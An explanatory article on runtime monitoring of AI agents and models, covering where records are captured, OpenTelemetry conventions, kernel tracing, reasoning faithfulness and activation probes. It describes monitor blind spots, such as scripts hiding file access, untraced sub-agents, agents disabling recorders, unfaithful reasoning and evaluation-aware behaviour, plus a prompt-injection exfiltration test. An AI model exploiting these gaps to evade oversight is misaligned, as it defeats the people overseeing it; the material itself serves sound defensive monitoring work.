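# Runtime monitoring of AI systems: what is collected, how often, and what is lost

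## What runtime monitoring is and what it records

Runtime monitoring of an AI system means recording what the system does while it is in use and checking those records, so that people or programs can notice trouble and act on it. The system may be a chatbot, a program that writes and runs code for hours without supervision, or a robot on a pavement. A monitor is the program or person that reads the records and judges whether something is wrong. It can be as simple as a rule that raises an alert when a payment exceeds a limit, or as elaborate as a second AI model that reads everything the first one writes.

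Companies monitored their software long before they used AI, and much of the vocabulary of runtime monitoring comes from that earlier practice. The older methods mainly track whether a system is running, and they count a web server as healthy if it returns a success code. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares AI agents with conventional operating systems, points out that a success code from an AI system is no evidence that its answer is correct. A monitor of an AI system therefore needs to record the content of what the system read, wrote and did, as well as the state of the computers it runs on.

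### Testing, monitoring and auditing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of an AI system that is already in at least partial working use. The definition covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not measures of the economy or of how widely people adopt AI. It is broad enough to include a yearly test of answer quality. Runtime monitoring is the narrower activity of examining the records a system produces as it runs, usually to catch a problem while somebody can still limit the damage.

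Before release, developers test the system on prepared tasks in a controlled environment. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why this testing leaves gaps. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and real users and surroundings vary more than any test set does. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

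The system also keeps changing after testing. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating agents, finds that monitors in the literature commonly look for three kinds of change: drift in the system's memory and the documents it retrieves, new versions or data formats in its tools, and shifts in its environment or workload. For example, a supplier may rewrite a tool after the agent that uses it has passed every test.

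An audit examines a system and its operator at a chosen time, often through outsiders, against a standard or a set of rules. Auditors can look at contracts, staffing and training data, which runtime records do not contain, but they may arrive months after the events. They also depend on monitoring, since they can only examine records that somebody captured and kept. The boundary between monitoring and auditing is unclear even to practitioners. A participant in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship as an open question. Little research joins the two. The classification in *Beyond Component Testing* has only six entries that pair a mainly regulatory paper with a runtime monitor.

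How often to monitor is also an open question. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether checks should run on a schedule or in response to particular events, and what should prompt a new evaluation. NIST does not specify a frequency. One frequency is unlikely to suit every system, because a moving machine can hurt someone within a second, while a slow decline in the quality of answers may take weeks to show.

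Rao and colleagues also sort monitoring into six categories by what it is for:

- Functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring covers whether the infrastructure gives a steady service.
- Human factors monitoring covers the quality of the outputs and how transparent the system is to the people who deal with it.
- Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse.
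- Compliance monitoring covers laws, standards and internal rules.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects, including whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

The categories overlap, as the NIST report acknowledges, and one record can serve several of them. If an agent opens a file of customer data, the entry matters for security and compliance, and perhaps for functionality if the agent opened the file by mistake. Runtime records are less useful for categories toward the end of the list, because a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single session. The scheme draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, so it is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult but a weaker one to which methods work.

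### Two examples and the basic words

Two invented systems make the vocabulary concrete.

A software company asks an AI agent to find and fix a bug in its billing program. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model here is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It processes text in tokens, which are each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as "open this file" or "run this command", and the software around the model carries it out and returns the result.

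This agent works for 3 hours. It makes 200 model calls and 300 tool calls (one model reply can request several tools) and generates 400,000 tokens, an average of 2,000 per model call. The transcript, which is the full text of the session, is longer because it also includes the instructions and whatever the tools returned. It may not fit into the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

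The other system is a delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk. It has four cameras that each record 30 frames a second, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects in 10 sweeps a second, and a motion sensor that reports acceleration and turning 200 times a second. Together they produce 330 records every second, compared with the agent's 500 calls in an afternoon. The agent produces far fewer records, but judging them requires knowing the context, because opening a file may be routine or a serious breach depending on the file and the task.

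OpenTelemetry is an open-source toolkit for recording what software does. Its *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from a software component. A metric is a number that summarises a period, such as an error rate. "300 tool calls in 3 hours" is a metric, and nobody can tell from it which files the agent opened. A span records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start, end and attributes. The linked spans from one task form a trace. Logs often lack context on their own, so OpenTelemetry recommends tying them to spans.

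A stream is one continuing source of records, such as the agent's tool calls or the frames from the robot's left camera. Sampling means keeping or examining only part of a stream. The sampling rate is how many times a second the system records the stream. At 30 frames a second, the robot moves 5 centimetres between frames. At one frame a second, it moves 1.5 metres, and a small obstacle could pass out of view in between. The review fraction is the share of recorded activity that a monitor examines. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that reaches any monitor, so a monitor can read every line of a log and still miss activity that was never logged.

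Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, and throughput is how much a monitoring system can handle in a given time. If a reviewer needs one minute to judge each tool call and the agent makes 100 calls an hour, the backlog grows by 40 calls an hour. A second reviewer raises capacity to 120 calls an hour, which is enough to keep up, but each judgement still takes at least a minute, which is too late if the call has already deleted a database.

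### The streams

Operators of AI systems can collect data streams from the model, the software around it, the computers it runs on and, in a robot, physical sensors. These streams differ greatly in size.

| Stream | Form | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Text of the input and the reply, with time, model name and token counts | What information the model had and what it answered |
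| Tool calls | Structured records of the tool, its arguments, the result and the duration | Which actions the agent requested and what came back |
| Reasoning text | Intermediate steps that the model writes before it answers or acts | A plan or a motive, if the model writes it down |
| Activations | Numbers that the network computes internally for each token | Patterns inside the model that may not appear in its text |
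| Messages between agents | Text with sender, receiver and task identifier | Which agent handed which job to which other agent |
| Permission records | Accounts, access rights and approvals | Whether the agent had authority for an action |
| System and network logs | Timestamped entries from the operating system and the network | Programs, files and connections, including some that the tool-call record misses |
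| Hardware metrics | Numbers at regular intervals for processors, memory and temperature | Overload, faults and unexpected computing work |
| Cameras | Images | People, obstacles, signs and the state of the ground |
| Laser scanner | Sets of distances | Position and outline of nearby objects |
| Motion sensor | Acceleration and rotation | Bumps, tilts, falls and sudden braking |

Few operators have all of the software streams. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 approaches to capturing agent records and found that inputs, outputs and timings are commonly recorded, while reasoning and permissions are recorded less often. According to the paper, this is because a recorder can capture a tool's input and output directly, whereas the model has to expose its reasoning and a permission has to be matched with the action it governs. For example, the logging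 framework *AgentTrace* (2026) stores a reasoning entry only when the model's reply contains a marked reasoning segment. Without one, the record covers what the agent did, and anyone reading it has to guess the reasons.

The content of the records matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Programmers largely fix the format and parameters of requests between conventional services in advance, as *Agent System Operations* (2026) notes, while an agent generates new inputs at each step. A trace showing that the billing agent called its command tool is therefore nearly useless unless it includes the command.

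### The path of a record

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a NIST draft about ordinary computer logs, divides log management into generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of data. For monitoring, it is more useful to treat disposal as part of storage and to add the action taken after review, which gives five stages: capture, transport, storage, review and response. Information can be lost at any of them. Suppose that in its second hour the billing agent opens a file of customers' card numbers that it does not need for the repair.

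Capture is the moment when software writes the record. If the agent opens a file with its file-opening tool, the tool-call stream contains the file's name. If it writes and runs a small script to open the file, the stream may show only that a script ran. In that case, the file's name is either in the operating system's log or not recorded at all. Most of the approaches Wang and colleagues reviewed record from inside the agent's own software. A smaller group observes from outside, and only a few do both.

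Transport moves a record from the machine that produced it to where a monitor can use it. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes how a model's internal data can arrive faster than the connection can carry them, pile up in the graphics processor's memory, and eventually block the model's own computation. The operator then has to accept an incomplete record or slower computation. Records can also arrive intact but not linked to one another. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, five agents each write their own log, so following one request requires joining the logs of all the agents it reached.

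Compression and deletion remove information from stored records, sometimes before anyone knows what matters. A fault may appear long after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an out-of-date memory entry at step 3 that produces a failure at step 18. Some of the loss is deliberate. A complete record of the billing agent's tool call would include the result, which would put a second copy of the card numbers in the monitoring store. A careful operator might keep the file's name and discard its contents, but could not then establish exactly which customers' data the agent had read.

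During review, a monitor examines the records it has received. A reviewer who samples 30 of the 300 tool calls at random has a 10% chance of seeing any given call, whereas a program can check all of them. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adds each new event to the trace and tests the trace against every safety property on a list. If it finds a violation, it pauses the agent, rolls back the action or escalates to someone else. If the result is inconclusive, it increases a counter. This avoids missing events through sampling, but the monitor can only find violations of the listed properties, and it relies on a complete record from the earlier stages.

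The response depends on whether the system waits for the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, separates events that only report an activity from events that hold an operation back until the monitors have returned a result. An inline check must finish before the action takes effect, so it could stop the agent from opening the file. A background check runs alongside the action or afterwards. It could lead an engineer to cut off the agent's access, but the card numbers would already be in the transcript. According to *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026), most tools for observing agents work after the fact and do not directly influence the run they record.

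Information is also lost between the monitor and the person who has to act. An alert that reads "unusual file access" doesn't identify the file or the task, so the engineer on duty may dismiss it. Participants in the NIST workshops had a more basic problem because they did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

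## Recording an agent's API calls, tool use and system activity

An operator can record an agent's behaviour inside the agent's own software, at a gateway that its calls pass through, or in the operating system of the computer it runs on. Many of those calls go to an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Each point gives a different record of the same event, and some events appear at only one of them.

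In its second hour, the billing agent writes a short script that opens every file in the company's data folder and counts the badly formed rows. It runs the script with one call to its command tool. The folder holds 12 files, including the file of card numbers. The script finishes in 2 seconds and prints "3 malformed rows".

| Capture point | Record of this call | Missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
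| Inside the agent, without content | The command tool started at 14:12:07 and finished 2 seconds later without an error | The command, its output and the files |
| Inside the agent, with content | The same, plus the command that ran the script and the output "3 malformed rows" | The files that the script opened |
| Model gateway | A model reply that requests the command, and a later request to the model that contains the output | The exact running time and the files |
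| Operating system | The agent's process started a Python process, which opened 12 files (each listed by name), made no network connection and ended | The purpose of the script and the task it belonged to |

The card file's name appears only in the operating system's record. A reviewer could see from the text of the script, which the agent wrote in an earlier tool call, that it opens everything in the folder, but would still need to find out what the folder contained when the script ran. But a reviewer with only the operating system's record could not tell whether the agent was repairing software or collecting card numbers to steal.

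### Inside the agent software

Developers instrument an agent by adding code that records its calls to models and tools. A common form is a wrapper around the function that runs a tool. The wrapper records the time and the arguments, runs the function, records the result and saves these details as a single record called a span. Because the wrapper is part of the agent's software, it can also store the agent's name, the task and the messages that led to the call. If the function starts another program, the wrapper does not record what happens inside that program.

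Recording an agent's activity mainly requires engineering work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) sets out the steps for an agent framework, a ready-made library for building agents. Developers have to find suitable places to attach the recording code, translate the framework's operations into shared field names, test the resulting records and maintain the code as the framework changes. This takes substantial time for each new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work. The agents propose a plan and write the code, a program called Weaver checks the records, and engineers review both the plan and the code.

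### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Shared field names let one monitor read records from agents built on different frameworks. OpenTelemetry publishes such names as conventions for generative AI, with a type of span for each kind of operation. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the gateway supplier TrueFoundry, lists the current types, including those for model calls, document retrieval, memory operations, tool execution, creating an agent, invoking an agent, planning and running a workflow. Separate conventions cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

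The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026. Many of the standard fields are only recommended, so a span can omit them and still follow the conventions.

| Span | Standard fields | Fields that the operator has to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider, requested model, token counts, reason the model stopped, type of any error | System instructions, input messages, replies, definitions of the available tools |
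| Tool execution | Operation, tool name, call identifier, type of any error | Arguments and result |
| Document retrieval | Operation, data source, type of any error | Search text and the documents it returned |

By default, the conventions leave out the content of prompts, replies and tool calls. The billing agent's 300 tool calls would produce 300 spans with tool names and durations, but without the commands that a monitor needs to judge the calls.

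OpenTelemetry leaves content out because it is often large and sensitive, so storing it can be expensive and privacy rules may restrict who can read it. Operators who want the content can record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to manageable volumes and settings such as testing before release. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting a reference to it on the span. Engineers can then see timings without seeing customers' messages, but a monitor that judges the agent's actions needs permission to read both stores. Even when content is recorded, it may be incomplete, because the conventions allow recording software to shorten long messages.

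The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and, according to its *Moved* notice, no longer maintains the old page. According to Wang, the new repository still lists them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens and split the spans for invoking an agent into two kinds. OpenTelemetry asks developers of existing recording software to keep the older names as the default until the operator chooses the new ones. A company can therefore have old and new names in the same data store, and a search for only the new name will miss some agents without producing an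 error.

### At a gateway

A gateway is a server that receives an agent's requests, records them and forwards them to the model provider or the tool. Cloudflare's gateway, as described in its *OpenTelemetry* documentation, exports the model's name, token counts, prompts, replies and an estimated cost for each request. To use it, a developer sends the agent's model requests to the gateway's address and enters the address where the records should go. The agent must also include its trace's identifier in each request to link these records to the rest of the trace.

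The shared names are also far from settled. Cloudflare's documentation says that its exported fields follow OpenTelemetry's conventions, but Cloudflare calls the provider field `gen_ai.model.provider` and has its own names for prompts and replies. An operator who combines gateway records with records from inside the agent would have to translate between the two sets of names.

A model gateway can record the results of tools that run elsewhere, because agents usually send the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, with each model request. After the billing agent runs its script on the company's own computer, its next request contains the script's output, "3 malformed rows". The gateway has no record of what the script did before it printed that line. It also misses requests that don't pass through it, such as any the script sends directly to a model provider.

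Operators can put gateways in front of tools as well. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logging describes a method by Mishra and colleagues that places a shared gateway between agents and outside services. The method links each action to the agent that delegated it and the authorization for it. Another method, Agent-Sentry, intercepts security-sensitive tool calls before they run. A gateway is a convenient place for an inline check because a call cannot continue until the gateway forwards it.

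The extra stop also adds a delay. As an illustration, a gateway that added 20 milliseconds to each of the billing agent's 500 model and tool calls would add 10 seconds to a 3-hour session. A gateway that waits for a monitor's result could add much more.

### In the operating system and the network

Programs use the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and send data over the network. A recorder in the kernel can therefore capture these actions by any program that the agent starts, including a script created after the operator installed the recorder. On Linux, operators can do this with eBPF, a facility for attaching small programs to events in the kernel. Before loading each of these programs, the kernel checks, among other things, that it uses memory safely and will finish.

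*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record both the messages between an agent and its model and the agent's effects on the computer. The messages are encrypted when they cross the network, so AgentSight copies them inside the encryption library on the agent's computer, where the text is still readable. It also records new processes (running programs), opened files and network connections. A busy computer produces many such events, so AgentSight tracks every process that descends from the agent and discards events from other processes inside the kernel.

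AgentSight then matches the model's replies with the events that follow them, using the process tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and any filenames, addresses or commands that appear in both records. A second language model searches the combined trace for suspicious sequences. The agent's code does not have to change, but the operator needs enough control over the computer to load programs into its kernel.

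In one test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to build a project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt led the agent to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which the second model classified as an attack with high confidence. This shows that the combined record can contain the whole sequence, from the web page to the outgoing data. Because the test used only one planted attack, it doesn't measure how many attacks the method would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

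To measure the overhead, the AgentSight team ran three tasks three times each, with and without recording:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 seconds | 132.33 seconds | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 seconds | 23.64 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 seconds | 92.72 seconds | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, or about 5 minutes in the billing agent's 3-hour session. The paper describes the overhead as less than 3%, although two of the three tasks exceeded that. Three runs is also a small sample, because a model's replies vary in length and speed, and some of the difference may come from that variation.

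A later system, *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), follows the agent's influence through files. Suppose the billing agent's script saved its findings in a file, and a scheduled program read that file an hour later. A recorder that follows only the agent's processes would miss the connection, because the scheduled program is not a descendant of the agent.

Agent-Warden handles this by marking the agent's process and spreading the mark under four rules:

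1. If a marked process starts another process, the new one receives the mark.
2. If a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark.
3. If an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. When a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark.

These rules can mark too much. A parent process receives the mark even if it never used anything its child produced, so an investigator may have to rule out connections that had no effect.

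Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a prepared sequence in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file and an independent program later read it. They ran the same sequence with Langfuse, which records from inside the agent's software. Langfuse captured the agent's own events but had no record of the independent program, which nobody had instrumented. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the software and two types of processor. Because the runs repeated one known sequence, they are evidence of reliability on that sequence but provide little evidence about behaviour the researchers did not plan for.

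The measured overhead was 0.2% to 1.1% on an x86-64 computer, the type common in desktops and servers, and 3.5% on a smaller ARM computer. On the x86-64 machine, results varied between rounds by more than the overhead. The workload ran 1,000 cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files. It was more intense than most agent sessions, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for model replies.

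Neither study measured the overhead of the other capture points. Cui and colleagues left Langfuse out of their timing comparison because it records a different set of events. The percentages therefore show that recording in the kernel can add little overhead, but not that it adds less than instrumentation or a gateway.

Kernel recording also has gaps. Agent-Warden does not follow data through network connections, shared memory or pipes, which pass one program's output directly to another. It also loses the marks on files when the computer restarts, and sometimes when memory runs short. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries where AgentSight records "tamper-proof", but Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. An agent with full administrator rights might be able to switch the recorder off.

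Where a tool runs also limits what the operator can record. If it runs on a supplier's server, the kernel on the operator's computer handles only the connection to it. An ordinary network log would show the address, the time and the amount of data, but not the content, which is encrypted. The same applies to an agent that runs entirely on the model provider's computers, so the operator depends on the provider's records. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to offer such records in a public beta in October 2026. Customers can export traces from its API, managed agents and developer libraries to their own monitoring tools.

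### What published methods record and omit

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these methods. Their survey covers 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, including the 16 capture methods from the previous section. They compare where each method records, what it keeps, and whether it works from inside or outside the agent.

Most of the methods record individual model and tool calls well and can link each one to its session. They record exchanges between agents less consistently. For example, a log may show that one agent sent a message at 14:05 and another deleted a file at 14:06, but not whether the message caused the deletion. Some methods preserve that connection by storing the sender and receiver of each message, or an identifier that is passed along with the delegated task.

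Omitting permissions is more serious for anyone investigating an incident. If the record doesn't include the access rights the billing agent had when it opened the card file, an investigator can look up its account's current rights, but these may have changed since. One of the few methods that address this, by Kaptein and colleagues, preserves the agent's identity and the path of its actions so that a monitor can compare each new action with a policy.

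Methods that work from outside the agent's software, by contrast, capture activity beyond it but have little information about the task. Vispute and colleagues describe one of the few methods that record from both inside and outside. It stores the agent's stated intent, evidence and changes of plan together with operations that a recorder can observe from outside.

The survey is better evidence about research than about commercial practice because Wang and colleagues excluded industrial documentation and papers that only introduced a tool without enough technical detail. Commercial products may record more or less than the published methods do.

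### Failures that leave a poor record

A recorder can run without interruption and still produce a misleading record of what went wrong. If the billing agent runs the company's tests and 14 of them fail, a simple wrapper may write a span without an error because the command tool successfully ran the tests and returned the output. To avoid this, developers can record the command's exit code, a number that programs return to indicate success or failure. But the exit code can still indicate success if the agent wrote the command in a way that ignores errors.

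Failed calls can also leave less information than successful ones. In the April 2026 conventions, the field for a tool's result applies only if the call succeeded. The standard error field holds a category such as "timeout", which gives little information about what the tool was doing. A crash can remove even that category, because recording software commonly exports a span only after the step has ended. If the agent's process stops halfway through a call, the monitor may never receive the last and most useful span. A recorder in the kernel can still record the process's exit.

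Some failures produce no error at any step. *Agent System Operations* describes a coding agent that finishes building a program that still contains bugs. It also describes an agent that stops investigating a fault too early and gives a shallow diagnosis, with nothing abnormal in its execution. The billing agent's final message, "the bug is fixed", is text that the model generated, so an operator needs a separate record of the test results to know whether it is true.

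Other failures become clear only over several calls. Zheng and colleagues ran a research agent that called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and repeated the same call. Each failed call looked like a minor fault on its own. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and its second model identified the loop from the sequence of calls.

### Scripts that appear as one call

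The number of tool calls is a poor measure of how much an agent has done. The billing agent's script opened 12 files in one tool call, and it could as easily have opened 12,000. A limit of 10 file-opening calls an hour would not have stopped the script, because it opened the files without calling the file-opening tool.

Recording the text of every script helps, but the text may not determine what happens, because the script might select its files while it runs, as the billing agent's does, or download further code. Operators can also replace the general command tool with narrower ones, such as a tool that opens a single named file. This produces clearer records and makes permissions easier to check, but the agent can no longer handle tasks that its developers did not foresee. That may be too restrictive for an agent that writes software, in which case recording in the operating system is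 more practical.

Some monitoring programs list the running processes at fixed intervals, so they can miss processes that start and end between checks. A program that checks every 10 seconds has a 20% chance of catching a script that runs for 2 seconds. Cui and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could run and remove a script within milliseconds. A recorder that responds to each new process does not have this problem.

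### Sub-agents outside the trace

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. The billing agent might start one sub-agent to search the code and another to write tests. *Agent System Operations* notes that many recent frameworks create sub-agents during the task, based on the user's request. So the operator may not have a complete list of them in advance.

Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises developers to give every agent its own name. The calling agent should record the handoff, and the sub-agent should record its own model and tool calls. If a sub-agent has no name, its spans appear as "Unknown" in Honeycomb's display. If nobody has instrumented the sub-agent, the trace contains the handoff and perhaps the final answer, but nothing in between. A monitor could easily mistake this for a step with little activity.

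A sub-agent's activity can also be fully recorded but missing from the task's trace. If the calling agent does not pass on the trace's identifier, the sub-agent's spans form a separate trace. Honeycomb's documentation requires the same conversation identifier on every span in a conversation, but OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions require one only when it is available. An operator can test for this by starting a sub-agent with a known task and checking whether its calls appear under the original trace.

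Kernel recording can find sub-agents that run as separate processes, even if they have no instrumentation. In another test, Zheng and colleagues recorded six coding agents working on the same project, which produced 3,153 events after merging. The record showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked, a delay that would be hard to explain from each agent's own log. But if several sub-agents share one process, kernel events may not be enough to tell them apart. If a sub-agent runs on another company's servers, the operator's records contain only the request and the reply.

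## Recording reasoning text and internal activations

The tool-call and operating-system records show that the billing agent's script opened the file of card numbers, but not whether the model had singled out that file or had just written a script that opened everything in the folder. Evidence about this has to come from the model itself. An operator may be able to record the reasoning text the model writes before it acts, and the probabilities it calculated for each token. Some operators can also record its activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it runs.

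Access depends mostly on who runs the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and a company that runs one on its own computers can record all of its reasoning text and internal activations. A customer of a model provider receives only what the provider returns.

| Record | Operator who runs the model | Customer of a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | All of it | Often a summary, or nothing |
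| Token probabilities | Every token the model could have chosen | Sometimes, for a few of the likeliest tokens |
| Activations | Any layer, if the software that runs the model exposes it | Normally none |

A provider may withhold the reasoning text but report the number of reasoning tokens, so customers can tell how much they are missing. Providers can record everything their own models compute, so they can run checks on a customer's session that the customer cannot.

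### How often reasoning text names the real influence

Reasoning text is good evidence only if it mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers call such text faithful, and they usually test for this by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model then chooses B when the correct answer is C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

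Early results were poor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included visual patterns, metadata and information that would be unethical to use.

A second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorts 10,506 cases in which models followed a hint to a wrong answer by where the hint appeared in their text:

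| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore find a mention in 87.7% of these cases, compared with 32.8% for one that reads only the answer. Customers who never receive the reasoning can find only the mentions that appear in the answer or, if they receive a summary of the reasoning, those that the summary kept.

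The 87.7% is not directly comparable with the much lower earlier rates, because the paper counts keywords related to the hint, and a model can write "the professor suggests B" without acknowledging that this decided its answer. The models and hints also differ. Even within the study, results varied widely with the kind of hint. Models mentioned the professor in both places in 58.8% of the cases where that hint influenced them, but in 72.2% of the cases with consistency hints, they mentioned the hint only in the reasoning.

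Multiple-choice questions may also make reasoning text look less faithful than it is on harder work, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out in writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. If so, the billing agent's reasoning should be fairly informative about how it traced a bug through many files. It may be less informative about why it opened one extra file, a decision that takes no working out. The paper also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

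Another weakness of planted hints as a test is that the researcher knows what to search for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes a case without a planted hint. A user asked for an invented historical timeline that contradicted Woodrow Wilson's real neutrality, but the model's knowledge of the real Wilson overrode the request. In 27 of 30 samples, the reasoning didn't mention how the timeline would portray Wilson. The other three stated his neutrality as a fact, without mentioning that the prompt said the opposite. A person reading any of these samples would have had trouble identifying the influence, and a keyword search would not have helped.

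OpenAI reports that reasoning text is becoming a less reliable window into its newest models.

Reasoning text is therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the billing agent writes that it will copy the card numbers, an engineer should act on that, but if its reasoning doesn't mention the card file, the engineer learns very little about why the agent opened it.

### Token probabilities

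For each token, a model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. An operator can record the probability of the chosen token and of a few alternatives. Suppose the billing agent writes "delete" in a command when "delete" had a probability of 0.52 and "archive" had 0.44. The transcript contains only "delete", but the probabilities show that the model came close to a different action and might take it if someone ran the same step again.

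Token probabilities depend partly on wording, so they can be misleading as a measure of the model's confidence in a fact. A model can express one claim in many ways, so a low probability may reflect a choice between "fixed" and "repaired" rather than doubt about the bug. A passage's probability also falls as it gets longer. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the sentence has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Monitors that compare passages of different lengths therefore usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities.

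Reasoning can also make the final answer look more certain than it should. Once the billing agent has written "the bug is in the tax module" in its reasoning, it will probably name the tax module in its answer with a probability close to 1, even if it had little basis for that statement. The probabilities from when the agent first settled on the tax module would be more useful, but a customer who receives only the answer doesn't have them.

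### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These vectors, called activations, take up far more space than the text, so an operator may prefer to calculate a score from them while the model runs and keep only the score.

A probe is a small classifier that calculates such a score for one property, such as whether a request concerns a cyberattack. The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build and use one, a developer does the following:

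1. Collect examples with known labels, such as attack requests and harmless programming requests, and run them through the model.
2. Choose a layer. Developers often use one near the middle of the model.
3. Take the vector h that the model computes at that layer for each token.
4. Compute the score w·h + b for each token. Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number that shifts every score up or down.
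5. Combine the token scores into one score for the request or session.
6. Raise an alarm if the combined score is above a threshold.

The expression w·h means multiplying each number in h by the matching weight in w and adding the results. Suppose h has three numbers instead of thousands, and that h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b is −0.5. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5, which equals 1. The sigmoid function can turn this score into a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.73.

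A training program can adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups of labelled examples as well as possible. A simpler method is to use the difference between the two groups' average activations as w. Either way, the probe can only detect a property that somebody thought to collect examples of.

### Short events in long sessions

How a probe combines its token scores can matter as much as its weights. Suppose the billing agent generates 400,000 tokens in a session, and a probe with a threshold of 0 gives each ordinary token a score of −2. In one version of the session, the agent writes a 40-token passage about copying the card numbers, and each token in it scores 8. In another, a single harmless token happens to score 8.

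| Session | Mean of all tokens | Highest token | Highest mean over 10 consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens only | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| One stray token | −2.000 | 8 | −1 |
| 40-token passage | −1.999 | 8 | 8 |

The passage changes the mean by only 0.001, so a monitor that uses the mean will almost certainly miss it. The maximum preserves the passage's signal but gives the stray token the same score. Taking the highest average over short windows separates the two.

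A threshold that works well on short conversations can produce frequent false alarms on long ones, because a single stray token can trigger an alarm. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 2,000-token model call has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, and a 400,000-token session has a 33% chance.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this problem on real activations in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on long ones containing whole code repositories. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just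 before the last repository.

The table shows selected results, along with those for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the team prompted it to classify the same inputs.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
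| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% |

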